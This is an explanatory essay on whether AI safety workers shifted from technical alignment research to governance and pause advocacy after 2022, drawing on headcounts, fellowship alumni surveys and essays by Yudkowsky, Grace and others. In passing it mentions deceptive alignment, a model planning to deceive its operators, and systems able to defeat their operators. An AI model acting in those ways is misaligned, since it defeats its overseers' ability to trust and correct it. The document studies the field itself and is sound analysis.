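# The shift of AI safety talent from technical alignment to governance and pause advocacy after 2022

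## The AI safety field before 2023, and three explanations of what followed

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Until about 2022, most people working in it full time did technical research. After that, a growing share of the field worked on regulation, public advocacy and campaigns to halt the most capable AI systems, and some research organisations rewrote their missions to match. Some of the people involved said they had stopped believing that technical research would succeed in time, while others had never done technical research.

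### Alignment, governance and pause advocacy

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Luke Muehlhauser, who led grants for AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, adds in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that the systems must still do what their designers want when they have become much more capable than those designers. Meeting this condition is much of the difficulty, since people cannot easily check work they cannot follow. One example of alignment research is the work of an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who studies which computations inside a language model produce a given answer. Anthropic is a frontier AI company, one of the few firms that train the most capable models.

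AI governance is research, policy drafting and government work on the rules and institutions that shape AI development. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) places this work on a spectrum, from researchers who ask which goals are worth pursuing, to people who draft specific policies and lobby for them, to civil servants who carry them out. An analyst at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, might argue for keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, which is one of Clarke's examples.

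Pause advocacy is campaigning for a temporary or indefinite halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. An organiser for PauseAI, a group founded in 2023, recruits volunteers to put up posters and write letters supporting an international moratorium. Like governance specialists, pause advocates want governments to act, but they address the public first and ask for much more.

Some jobs combine technical work and governance. An engineer at a government institute who tests whether a new model could help someone build a weapon is using a technical researcher's skills for a regulator's purpose. This work is usually called technical governance, and any measurement of the shift depends on whether it is counted as technical work or as governance.

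### A small field with few donors

McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, put the field at roughly 300 technical researchers and 100 people in non-technical work. The technical researchers worked at frontier AI companies, in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation on the list. The others worked at academic centres, think tanks and grantmakers, and on the policy staff of OpenAI and DeepMind. No group on McAleese's list existed mainly to campaign. The closest was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that he counted at four people. He was counting researchers, so he could have missed campaigners, but other accounts from the time do not describe a sizeable group of them either.

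Very few people funded this work. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) identifies Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as the largest donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund came second, funded mostly by the investor Jaan Tallinn. A third source, the FTX Future Fund, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, then shut in November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, drew about 40 percent of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy, so there were fewer independent donors than funds. AI companies also supported their own safety teams, which McAleese guessed was worth about another $32 million a year.

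A field in that position had an obvious practical reason not to pick a fight with AI companies. It also had arguments.

### Why the field avoided public campaigns

The field usually played what activists call an inside game. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the movement as having worked "mostly behind the scenes". Its members took jobs at AI companies, advised officials and published for one another.

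The blogger Scott Alexander defended this approach in August 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. Readers kept asking him why the AI safety field did not treat DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic the way environmentalists treat oil firms. He asked them to imagine Exxon and Greenpeace as members of one happy community who went to the same parties, and wrote that AI safety worked this way. People worried about AI risk had helped to found all three companies.

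Alexander's main answer was that a campaign to shame AI companies would slow only those that took safety arguments seriously, and so give the lead to those that did not. In his example, OpenAI might reach superintelligence in 2040, or Facebook might in 2044 if OpenAI slowed down. If American regulation slowed both, China might get there first, in 2048. He admitted that he had invented these dates, and the argument depends heavily on them. He allowed that the true gap might be thirty years, long enough to transform alignment research. A campaign would also alienate the field's allies. The companies employed safety researchers, paid them well and gave them access to the newest models. Most other AI researchers were neutral or mildly friendly, but might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Alexander called the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim".

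*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) is the best record of the other reasons people gave for not trying to slow AI, although it argues against them. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, had spent months arguing about the subject with colleagues. They told her that delay would gain only a few years, that nobody could persuade AI professors of the danger, let alone the public, and that regulators understood too little to write useful rules. Some thought safety research goes best just before dangerous systems arrive, so early delay would gain little. Grace also suspected less respectable motives, such as wanting to see the benefits of AI in one's own lifetime and not wanting to look like a Luddite. She agreed with another writer that the topic was under a "quasi-taboo". Her central complaint was that people applied a double standard, dismissing attempts to persuade governments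 as unrealistic while being ready to try to design a safe superintelligence.

Grace also used a simple game to challenge the argument from races. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes all ten of the other's units, so each player should always build. Grace then supposed that any building carries a 50 percent chance of destroying everything both players own. A player who expects the other to build should still build, because building loses 6 units on average and abstaining loses 10. A player who expects the other to abstain should also abstain, because building loses 1 unit on average and abstaining loses nothing. With these payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and never when it is above 90 percent. In between, each player does best to copy the other, which makes an agreement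 to hold back worth seeking. Grace chose the numbers for illustration, and they are not evidence about real companies or countries. But the game shows that the argument from races weakens as one's estimate of the danger rises, so a person who lost faith in alignment also lost a reason to stay quiet.

Another worry was that warning the public about AI could encourage people to build it faster. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, illustrated this in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023). In his example, someone tries to explain to a friend that AI will be powerful and that haste is dangerous, but the friend grasps only the first point and rushes to make sure the right country builds it first. Karnofsky said he had seen this happen in several significant cases, though he named none, and he feared it most among national security officials.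 He wanted people to discuss AI risk in detail, and thought slogans such as "AI development should be illegal!" could do more harm than good.

Governance specialists were cautious partly because they did not know what to ask for. After hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, Muehlhauser reported very little consensus, even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. Clarke warned that a badly chosen policy could do harm by constraining later ones. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people with knowledge of the subject and received 107 replies. It still regarded "limited strategic clarity" as a key bottleneck. Alexander reported that when he asked AI policy people for the plan, they thought somebody else was working on it.

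In the meantime, Muehlhauser advised people to build skills and a reputation, preferably in governments or large technology firms, and to be ready for an "AI crunch time" when the most important decisions would be made. So some of the people who became visible in AI policy after 2023 may have been carrying out a plan they had made years before, without having changed their minds about alignment.

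By 2023, the field's earlier caution looked like negligence to some of its members. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one organiser of outreach projects recalled that the field's thinkers had little faith in the public and had sometimes discouraged others from reaching out to it. Another participant replied that the field had been tiny, that few of its researchers had any talent for talking to people, and that for fifteen years voters had cared far more about the economy and health care. Both were speaking in hindsight, but their accounts fit what Alexander was writing the summer before.

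### Moves, newcomers and changed missions

The governance share of such a field can rise even if no alignment researchers have changed their minds. Migration here means a person leaving technical alignment work for governance or advocacy. Composition change means a change in the field's mix of work, which newcomers can produce without any migration.

In a hypothetical field of 300 technical researchers and 100 governance workers, 100 newcomers who all took governance jobs would raise the governance share from 25 to 40 percent without anyone switching. If instead 40 technical researchers switched to governance and 40 newcomers filled their old posts, the share would rise only to about 32 percent, and the number of technical researchers would stay at 300. Totals alone therefore cannot show how many people moved from technical work to governance, which requires individual career histories.

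An organisation can also change its mission, and a headcount by employer then reclassifies all its staff at once. Some of them may retrain. Others may leave for technical jobs elsewhere while the organisation hires policy people to replace them, so the organisation changes fields without its original researchers doing so. Relabelling an organisation can have the same effect on a headcount. After readers commented on his 2022 estimate, McAleese moved the company GoodAI from his non-technical list to his technical one, which reclassified about ten researchers although their work had not changed.

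### Three explanations

One explanation of the shift is alignment pessimism, the belief that technical alignment will probably not be solved before AI becomes dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, stated it most starkly in essays he published in 2022. If this belief drove the shift, people should have started moving that year, before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November made AI a political subject. The most pessimistic researchers should have moved first, while the optimists stayed in technical work. The shift should also continue when governments lose interest in regulation, because that does not make alignment easier.

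The timing test is weaker than it looks, because an early shift can reflect an accurate political forecast as easily as despair about research. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he had cut back his technical work during 2022 in favour of outreach because he expected a surge of public interest. He expected it partly because he thought language models would soon threaten Google's search business, and partly because well-connected people he met were growing anxious.

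A move into governance does not always imply pessimism about alignment. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* is a post addressed to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In the comments, one participant argued that language models had proved far easier to align than people expected in 2015. Another replied that this was also a reason to work on governance. The first agreed, but said that the kind of governance needed depends on how hard alignment is. The priority would be a means of delaying AI if alignment is very hard, and preventing criminals and armies from misusing obedient systems if it is easy. Pessimism should therefore be more evident in pause campaigns and treaty proposals than in policy work generally.

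The second explanation is the opening of policy windows, periods when political attention makes a policy change unusually achievable. A member of the Rethink Priorities survey team later regretted the survey's timing, because ChatGPT and the events that followed had opened several such windows just after the answers came in. On this account, people moved because governance work had become more useful, whatever they thought of alignment. If so, the shift should begin in 2023, include optimists as well as pessimists, and weaken when the windows close. It should also vary by country, since governments gain and lose interest at different times.

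The third explanation is money and jobs. People can work full time only on what somebody will pay for, and young people in particular choose among the jobs available. If this drove the shift, the shift should track grants and vacancies across years and places. Unpaid campaigners and the growth of paid technical work are hard to explain this way. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Karnofsky, recalled that AI safety work had for years usually meant theorising about alignment or trying to make other people care, and said there was now plenty of concrete work for people of many backgrounds. For job growth to tilt the field towards policy, governance posts would have to grow faster than technical ones or be easier to get. Prestige may have drawn people towards research instead. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) gives a ratio of about 3.6 researchers to every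 advocate in American AI safety, and criticises the field for still giving more status to research.

These explanations can combine, even in one career. A researcher might lose faith in alignment in the spring of 2022, find nobody hiring for policy work, and take a foundation-funded fellowship in government in late 2023. That person would probably cite the doubt as the reason, while an observer who knew only the date would credit the political opening, and the foundation would count the move as a successful grant. Cases in which at least one explanation can be ruled out are more informative, such as a pessimist who left research before ChatGPT without expecting any political opening, a campaigner who works unpaid, or an optimist who stays in policy after the government has lost interest.

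## How many people moved

Between 2022 and 2025, the share of the AI safety field working outside technical research grew from about a quarter to a little under half. It is unknown how much of that growth came from technical researchers changing jobs, because the headcounts only count staff by employer, and the surveys that follow individuals mostly record whether someone still works in AI safety, without separating technical work from policy. The available evidence suggests the growth came mainly from newcomers, with a smaller number of people switching.

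### The counts of 2022 and 2025

Stephen McAleese produced both headcounts that most discussion of the field's size relies on. For the 2022 count, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he listed organisations, estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on AI safety at each, and added up the estimates. Two people working half time count as one FTE. He trusted staff pages most, then what employees told him, then the number of distinct authors on an organisation's safety publications, and LinkedIn least. The totals were 277 technical and 86 non-technical FTEs, which he rounded to 300 and 100.

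He repeated the exercise in September 2025. This time he searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he described as an intuitive guess. The totals were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. Nobody appears to have published a comparable recount in 2026.

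McAleese's non-technical category covers more than AI governance. Besides think tanks and government offices, it includes forecasters, grantmakers, a group that supports whistleblowers, and campaigners such as PauseAI.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |
| Non-technical share | 25% | 45% | |

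If the non-technical share had stayed at 25 percent, a field of 1,100 would have had 275 non-technical workers. It had 500, which is 225 more. This difference shows the size of the shift toward non-technical work, but it doesn't tell us how many people changed careers.

The number of technical FTEs doubled over the same three years. McAleese's 2022 model, which extrapolated earlier growth, had predicted 484 for 2025, and he counted over 600. Part of the difference comes from a longer list of organisations, but the figures still suggest that more researchers joined technical alignment than left it.

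### How far the rise depends on counting rules

The 2022 baseline was uncertain. McAleese estimated that there were between 99 and 558 technical researchers and between 41 and 203 non-technical ones. He got these ranges by adding up the lower and upper bounds for every organisation, which makes them too wide unless all his errors ran in the same direction. Still, he said he had put less work into the non-technical figure and that the category was harder to define. One commenter, who wanted to count only people focused on AI safety, thought 55 was closer to the truth.

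A bigger difficulty is that the 2025 list includes older organisations that the 2022 list left out. Its itemised version has 489 non-technical FTEs at 45 organisations. Of these, 166 work at organisations that were already on the 2022 non-technical list, and 195 at organisations founded in 2023 or later. The remaining 128 work at organisations that existed by 2022 but were missing from that list, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and The Future Society, a policy nonprofit. Some of these organisations have surely grown since, but leaving their 2022 staff out of the baseline makes the later growth look larger than it was. The technical list has the same problem, though it is smaller relative to the list's size. About 140 of its FTEs are at groups that existed by 2022 and had no row of their own, although a catch-all row of 80 people covered some of them.

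Comparing only the organisations McAleese named in 2022 avoids most of this. The 12 bodies on his non-technical list went from 76 FTEs to 166. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, went from 10 to 40, and the forecasting group Epoch AI from 4 to 20. The 21 groups on his technical list went from 197 FTEs to between 200 and 235. That total is a range because the 2025 list included Apart Research twice, at 10 and at 40. McAleese promised to fix the mistake when a reader pointed it out. Within this fixed set of organisations, the non-technical share rose from 28 percent to between 42 and 45 percent, so the longer list doesn't fully explain the shift.

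The size of the rise depends partly on some questionable rows. The 2025 list includes 25 non-technical FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A researcher there replied that the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI called his own group's figure of 10 a major undercount and suggested 18. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40, while McAleese listed 30. With all three corrections, the non-technical share of the fixed set in 2025 falls to between 37 and 40 percent, which is still a clear rise, though a smaller one.

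The count for the Center for Human-Compatible AI also depends heavily on the definition of a researcher. In 2022 its website listed 40 people, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns. McAleese first put the number of researchers at 30, then lowered it to 25. A critic who went through the same website found about six people doing recognisable alignment research. Checking LinkedIn more carefully would not settle this disagreement, and anyone counting the whole field must make the same judgement for more than a hundred organisations.

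The figures for the frontier AI companies attracted the most surprise. The 2025 count gives Anthropic 40 technical safety FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. McAleese said he based these figures on the companies' research agendas and publications, and included only teams working full time on safety or interpretability. He accepted that he could be missing many employees who work on safety some of the time. Including them would raise the total, but the undercount would have to be very large to remove the shift. With 500 non-technical workers, the field would need 1,500 technical ones to bring the non-technical share back to 25 percent, which is 900 more than McAleese found. A consistent comparison would also add part-time safety researchers to the 2022 figure.

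Differences in how the two lists count unaffiliated people also raise the 2025 non-technical share. The 80 people in the 2022 catch-all row were mostly independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. The 2025 list has no equivalent row, only a few named individuals and 20 FTEs for one training programme. If 80 such people were still at work in 2025, the non-technical share that year was about 42 percent instead of 45.

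Classing technical governance work, such as model evaluation, as non-technical would instead make the shift look larger. McAleese counted model evaluators as technical: 31 FTEs at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose other 25 he counted as governance. Reclassifying all 100 evaluators would leave 500 technical and 600 non-technical FTEs, a non-technical share of 55 percent. None of the three organisations had a row in the 2022 data, so the baseline would stay the same and the rise since 2022 would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 30.

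McAleese's totals imply that technical work grew by 26 percent a year and non-technical work by 71 percent, but his fitted models give 21 percent and about 30 percent. One reason for the difference is that the models cover 2010 to 2025, so the last three years have limited weight. Another is that the non-technical model is a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year. Its percentage growth therefore keeps falling, so the 30 percent figure must be some kind of average.

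The more serious reason is how McAleese estimated past headcounts. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from nothing to its current size. In 2025 he assigned each organisation its current size in every year since its founding. GovAI had 40 FTEs in 2025, so this method also gives it 40 in 2018, although he had counted 10 there in 2022. When a reader objected that the new figure of about 50 technical researchers in 2015 was too high, he agreed and said this assumption was the cause.

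Adding up the 2025 sizes of all organisations that existed by 2022 gives about 400 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs for 2022, a non-technical share of 42 percent. The same list gives 44 percent for 2025. The share barely changes by this method because the method counts growth only when somebody founds a new organisation.

This probably explains why one reader of the 2025 figures concluded that governance had been growing more slowly than technical safety, even in the most recent three years. In the reconstructed series, technical work gains about 220 FTEs after 2022 and non-technical work gains 195, so the reader was right about the curves in absolute terms, though non-technical work grows slightly faster in percentage terms. But the curves exclude growth inside existing institutions, such as GovAI, which the two separate counts include.

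| Counting rule | Non-technical share, 2022 | Non-technical share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's rounded totals | 25% | 45% |
| Only organisations named in 2022 | 28% | 42–45% |
| The same, with three corrections from readers | 28% | 37–40% |
| Evaluators moved to the non-technical side | 25% | 55% |
| 2025 sizes projected back to 2022 | 42% | 44% |

The last row deserves little weight because it depends on an assumption that its author has conceded is wrong. The other rows all show a rise of at least nine points. Google Scholar profiles provide a rough outside check. McAleese found 45 researchers who had tagged their profiles "AI governance" in 2022, and over 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these tags themselves, and many who study AI governance have no particular interest in catastrophic risk, but the increase is similar to the fivefold one in his headcount.

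### From headcounts to moves

Suppose that *m* of the 300 technical researchers in 2022 had moved to non-technical work by 2025, and that nobody left the field. Then 300 + *m* new technical people and 400 − *m* new non-technical people must have joined to reach the 2025 totals.

| Researchers who moved (*m*) | New technical people | New non-technical people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 400 |
| 50 | 350 | 350 |
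| 150 | 450 | 250 |
| 300 | 600 | 100 |

Every row produces 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, so the headcounts are consistent both with no migration and with the departure of every technical researcher who was in the field in 2022. In each row, 700 of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count are new to it, and the number is higher if some of the original 400 left the field. A few of the 700 were already working in 2022 at organisations McAleese had missed. Most must be real newcomers, and there are many candidates, since fellowships expected to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 alone.

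The kinds of organisation that grew also give some idea of who filled the posts. Of the 195 non-technical FTEs at bodies dated 2023 or later, 85 are at three government offices: the European AI Office with 50, the governance side of the UK's AI Security Institute with 25, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation with 10. Offices like these need lawyers, economists and career officials as well as people who understand models, and a civil servant who transfers from another department has not moved from alignment research. Not all of them would say they work in AI safety, either. The European office, for example, enforces a law that covers much more than catastrophic risk.

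The nine organisations that McAleese labels "advocacy" have 79 FTEs, about 7 percent of the field, and the label covers policy nonprofits as well as groups that want a halt. PauseAI has 20 and ControlAI, a British campaign group, has 10. In 2022 the non-technical list included only one organisation that now has this label, the Future of Life Institute, with four people. Advocacy staff therefore grew quickly from a very small base, though a count of full-time staff leaves out the volunteers on whom such groups depend. Because advocacy groups employ so few people, the shift in paid work was overwhelmingly to governance, and pause advocacy contributed far more to public debate than to employment.

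One organisation, MIRI, changed its mission from technical research to advocacy. It appears twice in the 2025 data, as a technical organisation with 10 FTEs that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organisation with 5 FTEs founded the same year. The entries do not show whether any of the five advocacy staff had been among the ten technical staff.

The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, closed in the same year, which removed another 10 FTEs from the technical side without adding any to the non-technical side. Some of its researchers may now be counted under other organisations, technical or not, but the count doesn't track individuals.

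### Where the graduates of training programmes went

In this field, only training programmes regularly publish what their participants went on to do. The largest is MATS, which places fellows with established researchers in Berkeley and London for about three months. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. These cohorts are well suited to this question because they entered technical research around the time the shift began. Of the 72 alumni who replied, 49 percent worked or interned in alignment or in AI control, which is research on limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. Another 29 percent did alignment research independently. One person worked on making AI more capable.

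That leaves about 15 respondents, or 21 percent, who were doing something else. It is unlikely that all of them went into governance, but even if they did, the same rate among the 300 technical researchers of 2022 would mean that about 60 people moved into non-technical work, which grew by 400. By this estimate, migration could explain at most 15 percent of the growth.

The estimate is rough and could be too low. Only 46 percent of the alumni replied, and those who had left alignment had less reason to answer a questionnaire about it. MATS fellows are also early in their careers and have recently invested in technical skills, whereas a researcher who had worked on alignment for ten years might have had more reason to give up on it. The survey closed in 2024, so it doesn't cover later moves. Still, for migration to account for half of the increase, 200 of the 300 researchers would have had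 to leave technical work, and nothing in the alumni data suggests a rate near that.

More recent figures from the programme are less useful for this question. In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS reported that it had trained 446 fellows in four years and that about 80 percent of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. An announcement for the same cohort specifies that this share is based on alumni who graduated before 2025. It is close to the 78 percent in the earlier survey, but it measures a different category. Someone who left interpretability for a policy institute would have counted as leaving alignment in 2024, but would count as working in "safety/security" in 2026. The similar percentages therefore don't show how many people moved between technical work and governance.

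Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covered a wider group of 647 people whose LinkedIn profiles mentioned one of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and Talos, a programme that places people in policy jobs. About 80 percent still seemed to be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Around 30 people, or 4.5 percent, were at frontier AI companies in jobs outside the safety teams. Clay judged quickly, without a formal definition, whether each job counted as AI safety, and several readers found the 80 percent figure surprisingly high. The dataset does not separate technical jobs from governance jobs.

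Clay did, however, count how many fellows had gone directly from one programme to another, in either direction, and published the ten strongest links. This is close to a record of flows. Thirteen fellows had moved between MATS and SPAR (a part-time research programme), 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and 7 between MATS and ARENA (a course in machine learning engineering). On the governance side, 13 had moved between GovAI and ERA (a British fellowship), 9 between GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and 7 between GovAI and Talos. The links fall into two clusters, one around MATS and one around GovAI.

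Many fewer people moved between the clusters. MATS had 6 people in common with ERA, which takes both technical and governance fellows, and 4 with Talos. The link between MATS and GovAI is not in the top ten, where the smallest links have 4 people, so at most 4 people can have gone directly from one to the other, although the two programmes had 218 and 118 alumni in the dataset. If large numbers of junior researchers had trained in alignment, lost faith in it and retrained in policy, they should have shown up here. Some could have gone straight into a policy job without another fellowship, which Clay's data would not show, and people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off LinkedIn. But at the entry level, technical alignment and governance seem to be separate pipelines, with only a few people moving between them.

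The same dataset supports the idea that newcomers filled the field. Only 12.4 percent of the fellows had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand, and Clay concluded that the programmes mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence of fellowships. According to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), its summer and winter fellowships are for people early in their careers and for established professionals new to AI governance. The second group could include experienced alignment researchers as well as diplomats and competition lawyers.

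### What newcomers learn

If the field's mix of work changes mainly through newcomers, what programmes teach them matters more than whether veterans change their minds. After the winter of 2023–24, MATS, one such programme, announced that it would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and support mentors in AI governance. By the summer of 2024, it had at least four governance mentors, and its research tracks included technical governance, compute governance (using control over AI chips as a policy tool), and policy and strategy, alongside empirical and theoretical alignment work.

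This shift at MATS would raise the governance share of the field even if no established researcher moved. It also makes the alumni figures harder to interpret. A MATS graduate in a policy job may have trained for policy from the start, so an analyst who assumes that all MATS alumni have a technical background would count some newcomers to governance as people who left alignment.

Fellowship projects are an early sign of where the field is heading, because they show what senior people want done before it appears in publications or hiring. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected the projects and mentor streams publicly listed by MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Pivotal research fellowship, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg had been applying for such positions, mostly without success, and came to see each project as a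 senior researcher's bet on what the next generation should know. The method measures the supply of training directly, without relying on job titles or alumni surveys.

The tally of project themes covers four programmes and leaves out GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which form the governance cluster in Clay's data. MATS, SPAR and AI Safety Camp, which it includes, belong to the technical cluster, though they also take some governance projects. The tally is therefore good evidence of which kinds of technical work attract mentors, but weak evidence of how many newcomers to the field as a whole train for policy. It also counts projects on offer, which may not match the number of people who take them up or the work those people do a year later.

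Some programmes are now designed for technical people moving into policy. One is the Longitude DC Intensive, which cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring routes, added in November 2026. Its organisers evidently expect enough such people to fill a course. But "technical people" includes software engineers who have never worked on alignment, so even a full list of participants would need sorting by previous job to count those who came from alignment.

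### Data that would identify migration

Individual career histories would settle most of this, and much of the information needed is public. *Our Fellows* prints short biographies of ERA's participants. One participant in the technical governance track spent over a decade in finance and began working on AI governance in mid-2023. Another has a physics degree, worked as an engineer at Intel, and had most recently studied interpretability and deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. His project at ERA was a survey of what experts think about AI safety. A headcount would include both men as additions to governance, but the first seems to have been new to the field of AI safety. The second may have moved from alignment, depending on whether a spell of early research counts as having worked in it.

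A proper study could measure the shift in two ways. A researcher could list everyone who worked in technical alignment in 2022, using staff pages and paper authorship, and trace what each person did every year until 2026. This would give the rate at which people left, and it would include those who dropped out of AI safety or joined a company's product teams, who wouldn't appear in a study of governance staff. A researcher could also sample people in governance and advocacy jobs in 2026 and record what they did before, which would give the share who came from alignment.

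The two percentages can differ widely for the same set of moves. Fifty people would be 17 percent of the technical researchers of 2022, a serious loss, but only 10 percent of the non-technical workforce of 2025. Someone could honestly claim from the same fifty moves that "many" people in AI policy are former alignment researchers and that "few" alignment researchers have left.

It is feasible to estimate what share of governance workers have a technical alignment background. A random sample of 100 workers would give the share to within about eight percentage points, if the true share were around 20 percent. Larger studies of this type already exist for related questions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to recognise AI development jobs in American vacancies posted between January 2010 and February 2026, and used a separate dataset of employee profiles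 to estimate the size of the workforce. A version for AI safety would need a classifier that can distinguish alignment researchers from other machine learning engineers. The difference is rarely clear from job titles, so the classifier would probably have to use publications as well.

Researchers would need to decide how to classify evaluators before looking at the data. A person who leaves interpretability at Anthropic to test models for the UK's AI Security Institute could count as migrating or as changing jobs within technical work, depending on the rule. Since evaluators made up about a sixth of the technical workforce in 2025, a study that reported the result under only one rule could be misleading. Mission changes need similar care, because an employer's staff did not all change jobs on the date it rewrote its website.

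Dated job histories would also show how many of the moves came before ChatGPT. But they would not show whether a researcher left because alignment seemed hopeless or because it seemed to be going well enough without them. Learning that would require interviewing people, including those who considered leaving technical work and stayed.

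## Why doubt about alignment can lead to policy work

The argument for leaving alignment research because of pessimism is that if researchers can't make advanced AI safe before companies build it, somebody should slow the companies down. On this view, a researcher who expects to fail at making AI safe should help slow them down. In early 2022, few people in the field reasoned this way, and its best-known pessimist did not.

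### Two essays without a policy programme

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and that nobody else would. He thought the training schemes of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had no chance of working in time. He also thought Chris Olah's interpretability research might at best let someone at DeepMind warn that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. He expected managers to carry on despite the warning, because it would be uncertain and their rivals would be close behind.

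The date made some readers wonder whether Yudkowsky was joking. A colleague explained, with his approval, that only the title and one of the answers were jokes. Yudkowsky advised judging work by how much it raised humanity's odds of survival on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 then counts as much as doubling them from even to two to one, so even a pessimist always has a reason to keep working. But the essay did not propose campaigning for a halt. Yudkowsky expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

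He gave his reasons in June, in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022). He thought alignment was possible in principle, and wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he argued that researchers had limited time and could not learn from failure as scientists usually do, because a mistake with a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone. Tests on weaker systems might not help, since some problems might first appear when a system is capable of defeating its operators. He thought the existing field was making no real progress, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

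One of Yudkowsky's numbered points was that restraint by all the leading developers would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, he reasoned, so two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. The edition that MIRI later put on its website still includes this point. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody would have to use an aligned AI to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example of the power this would take was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he said he did not advocate it.

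Yudkowsky was therefore pessimistic about policy as well as alignment, and someone who expects both to fail has little reason to switch from alignment to policy. Not everyone at MIRI shared his outlook. In a survey about a year earlier, five of its researchers gave estimates of the chance of failure that ranged from 66 to 98 percent.

Readers soon objected. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, written that April, asked why anyone who was 99 percent sure an approach would fail should recommend that everybody keep working on it. It suggested alternatives such as persuading AI researchers to work on safety, or an international agreement to build many narrow systems instead of a general one. Yudkowsky's side argued that people should first win a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, because that ought to be far easier than banning advanced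 AI. The essay replied that there was no time to try that first. In the comments, its author added that the community had barely tried to get such a ban, so the lack of one was weak evidence that AI policy work would fail. Another commenter thought the ban was a fair test, since a campaign against AI would meet many of the same obstacles.

Less than a year after *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called for a halt. The article discussed in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023) asks governments to agree to an international ban and be ready to enforce it by attacking a rogue data centre. By 2024 MIRI expected to prioritise policy and communications over its own research. Yudkowsky now thought a halt was worth demanding, though he had become no more hopeful about alignment.

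### The case for buying time

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez had already drawn the practical conclusion before that article appeared. In November 2022 they wrote that until a few months earlier they had nearly always told technical people to work on the core problems of alignment. They now thought that 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers should work on "buying time", up from about 20 percent at the time. They assumed that advanced AI was 5 to 15 years away and that existing approaches to alignment would probably fail.

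They mainly argued that a researcher who delays AI by a year gives everyone in the field another year to work, whereas one who works for another year adds only that year of work. They also thought the best alignment researchers might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so if a median researcher delayed AI, most of the benefit would come from the extra time it gave the best researchers.

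Much of what they recommended was outside government policy, such as talks at AI companies, tests that could show a company its model was dangerous, and papers that made theoretical worries concrete. They said they had little experience of governance. A researcher who followed their advice might have stayed at the same workplace and written for a different audience, and a headcount would not show that change.

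Grace's essay, published the following month, addressed the belief that had kept Yudkowsky from proposing a policy. She argued that societies slow valuable technologies all the time, even though people treated a slowdown as unheard of. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified food have all moved more slowly than they could have.

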